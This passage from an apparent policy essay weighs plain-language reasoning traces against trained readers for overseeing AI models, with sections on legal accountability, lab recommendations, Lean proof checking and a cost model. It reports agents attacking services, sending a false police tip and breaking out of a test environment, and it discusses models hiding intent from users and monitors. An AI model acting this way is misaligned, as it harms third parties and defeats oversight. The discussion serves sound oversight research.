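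Judges and jurors have the least opportunity to learn to read a model's reasoning. As Just Security explains, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. The defendant would be a person or a company, not the model, but a reasoning trace could still matter if, for example, it showed that the model had interpreted a user's request as an instruction to break into a system. If the trace used private vocabulary, each side could bring an expert who translated it differently, and the jury could not check either translation.

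Most users won't see the reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending that developers publish them, because public attention could push developers to clean them up. Before approving an action, a user needs a plain and accurate statement of what the model is about to do. The model can include this statement in its answer, and the developer can check it against the action without making the whole trace readable.

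### The case for plain writing

If a trace is in ordinary language, people the developer didn't choose can check it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, did something similar with a prompt in August 2026. He read a technical report about agents that had, among other things, left public messages offering to help other agents with the same challenge. The report included the exact prompt, and Schneier (2026) concluded from it that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. This isn't evidence about traces, because people write prompts, but he needed no training or translator to question the official account.

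This kind of checking is especially important when someone may have to answer for what a model did. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers must not give up "scrutability" to gain capability. They begin with the year's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

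After an incident, people want to know whether the model misunderstood its task, followed a bad instruction or pursued something nobody had asked for. The answer affects who is to blame and what to fix. If only the developer's translator can read the trace, the evidence comes from the developer, which has the most to lose. The translation may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it.

Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Even before anything goes wrong, anyone who reviews such an argument has to judge whether the company has read the reasoning traces correctly.

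Plain writing also spares readers such as journalists, judges and rival researchers from relearning how to read each new version of a model, because they already know English.

Readable traces don't make a company accountable if nobody outside it can see them. Anthropic's redactions hid the evidence from the public, however clearly it was written. Plain writing helps an outsider only if logs exist and the developer, a court or a regulator gives them access.

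Another reply is that the law can hold developers responsible without reconstructing a model's reasoning. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, on American negligence law, argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because the path from its AI agent to an injury was novel, complex or obscure. If courts agreed, unreadable traces would be a poor defence, and developers would have a financial reason to avoid them. But this would settle who pays without showing what went wrong, and criminal cases would still depend on someone's state of mind.

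Ordinary readers can also make the same mistake. A judge, a journalist and a regulator might each read "watchers" in o3's traces as people who are watching, and their agreement would make the mistake more convincing. This problem arises with text that looks plain but isn't, and it is a reason to have at least a few trained readers check whether familiar words still have their usual meanings.

### The case for trained readers

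Training a reader puts no training pressure on the model's reasoning trace, so it creates no new incentive for the model to hide anything. It also doesn't affect the model's performance, whereas making models write readably has reduced measured performance by anywhere from almost nothing to 35 percentage points.

Leaving the trace alone may do less harm than the evidence from o3 suggests. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, even in the frontier models of the time. That is a reason not to rush into a legibility penalty, but developers still have reason to keep measuring, because OpenAI's more recent findings are less encouraging.

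Some reasoning is beyond an ordinary reader however it is worded. A number theorist would find the sentence "The extension ramifies only at 3, so its discriminant is a power of 3, up to sign" clear, but a plain version that was useful to most other people would have to teach them a lot of algebra. As models do more advanced work, overseers will need more specialists, whatever style the models write in.

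The best reply to this last argument is that learning a subject differs from learning a model's private vocabulary. Universities teach number theory, thousands of people know it, and it stays useful for a whole career. A developer can find a number theorist who has never worked for an AI company, but a person who knows what one version of one model means by "Redwood" probably learned it from the developer or from traces the developer supplied.

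The remarks an overseer most wants to find are rarely technical. "Don't tell the user yet" means the same thing in a proof as in a travel plan. A developer could therefore accept mathematics that only mathematicians can follow and still expect plain words for plans, permissions, refusals and anything about the people involved. This is a smaller demand than making all the reasoning readable to everyone, and most of the readers in the table could use the plainly worded parts.

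Training a reader doesn't guarantee that the reasoning trace will stay unchanged. Other parts of the model's training can still change it, and so can rewarding the model for satisfying the reader.

### What the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Security Institute recommend

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to preserve legibility mostly by avoiding choices that would destroy it. Its example is a developer that rejects a change to an algorithm because the change would improve capability only slightly and make the traces much harder to read. The Forum also prefers architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until researchers can learn as much by looking inside a model.

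These are defaults rather than rules. For example, the Forum's brief says that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might be worth using even if it made traces harder to monitor.

The AI Security Institute's main advice comes from a study based on 25 interviews with experts. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), recommend that developers track the properties that oversight relies on, preserve them by design and prepare fallbacks. Taylor gives more detail in a summary of the study:

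- Developers should use several methods of oversight, and keep the most informative and fragile ones out of training. The methods they hold back shouldn't be likely to fail for the same reasons as the ones they train against.
- They should keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, with logs good enough for someone to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.
- Risk assessments should forecast whether the necessary properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

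Neither set of recommendations includes a legibility penalty. The Institute's recommendations fit well with training readers, as long as the developer doesn't reward the model for satisfying those readers. Its fallbacks include training models to be better monitors and training the models under oversight to be more honest and forthcoming. Most of this work is at an early stage, but many of the experts thought it could become central with enough effort.

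According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest, or to reason more transparently, would behave that way in real use or only in training. A model trained with a legibility penalty could likewise write clearly in training and less clearly on unfamiliar work.

All of this advice is voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the Institute says it isn't trying to mandate requirements, though the practices it helps develop could later inform formal standards.

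### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, developers seem able to avoid the choice. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The kernel compares the proof with the theorem's statement and accepts it only if each step obeys fixed rules. A Lean proof may run to thousands of lines that few people could follow, but people can know that the theorem is true without reading them.

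A short example shows what the kernel leaves to human readers. Suppose a model has to work out how many minutes the traveller has to spare, when his train leaves in 25 minutes and the walk takes 30. It could submit this:

```lean
theorem minutes_to_spare : (25 : Nat) - 30 = 0 := by
  -- don't tell the user yet
  rfl
```

The kernel correctly accepts the proof. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which have no negatives, so Lean defines subtraction to stop at zero. Someone who reads the minus sign in its everyday sense might conclude that the traveller will arrive just in time, when he will actually be five minutes late. No one needs to read the proof, but someone who knows what the symbols mean in Lean has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter.

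The second line is a comment, which Lean discards before the kernel checks the proof, so changing its wording would not affect the result.

Checking correctness this way works because mathematicians can define a valid step in advance, without mentioning who took it or why. Lean's kernel therefore needs only the statement and the proof. A careless or dishonest author can't get the kernel to accept a false statement unless it has a bug or the author adds a false assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof relies on.

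Lean's kernel can't check a model's intent. If an honest model and a scheming one submit the same statement and proof, the kernel gives both the same verdict, so an overseer can't use the verdict to tell them apart. The models might differ in why they chose that theorem or in what they decided not to mention. Nobody knows how to write "this model is hiding something from the user" as a statement that a kernel could check, so an overseer needs other evidence, and here the best evidence is the comment that Lean discards.

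Formal checks can still reduce how much an overseer has to read. A program can confirm that the delivery model's route reaches every address on time, but it can't confirm that the model chose a coastal route for an innocent reason. If a developer can prove that a model's code never opens the answer key, it matters less whether the model considered opening it. Formal checks help wherever someone can state the requirement precisely, which is much easier for a sorting program than for an agent that answers email.

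### Putting a price on the choice

For the reasoning that no program can check, a developer has to compare costs. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that a legibility penalty costs \$2 million per model version, mostly in lost performance. Training a reader costs \$0.5 million per version, but the reader misses an average of 0.5 more incidents than overseers would with plain traces. The trained reader is cheaper when

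$$c_R+mL<c_P$$

where $c_R$ is the cost of training the reader, $m$ is the number of extra incidents it misses, $L$ is the loss from each one and $c_P$ is the cost of the penalty.

| Loss per missed incident | Cost of the penalty | Cost of the trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 million | \$2 million | \$1 million |
| \$3 million | \$2 million | \$2 million |
| \$5 million | \$2 million | \$3 million |

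Training readers is the better choice when an incident costs less than \$3 million, and the penalty is better when it costs more. A company might therefore reasonably train readers for a model that sorts photographs and pay for plain writing from one that manages a power grid.

This comparison assumes the penalty makes traces clearer without making them less candid. Suppose it also teaches the model to leave things out, so that overseers miss 0.2 incidents per version that they would have caught with candid plain traces. At \$5 million an incident, the penalty would then cost \$3 million, the same as the reader. If overseers missed 0.5 incidents because of the penalty, the reader would be \$1.5 million cheaper however much an incident cost. Knowing how much a penalty conceals is therefore at least as important to a developer as knowing how much it reduces performance.

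The number of readers matters too. If the developer, two outside evaluators and a regulator each trained their own reader, they would spend \$2 million in total, not counting the cost of any incidents they missed. They could share one reader for \$0.5 million, but then a mistake by that reader could mislead all four.

The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If an incident costs \$5 million in total but the developer bears only \$1 million, it will compare \$1 million for the reader with \$2 million for the penalty and choose the reader. Counting everyone's losses, the reader costs \$3 million, so the penalty would have been better. Making developers liable for the full harm would remove this difference, which is one reason the argument over negligence law matters here.

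Competition can also distort the choice. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each developer fears losing business to rivals that don't. The institute suggests voluntary agreements, domestic policy or international agreements, depending on how expensive monitorability turns out to be. It recommends that governments start building ways to verify compliance now. An inspector checking several companies' traces would have a much easier job if all the traces were in plain English.
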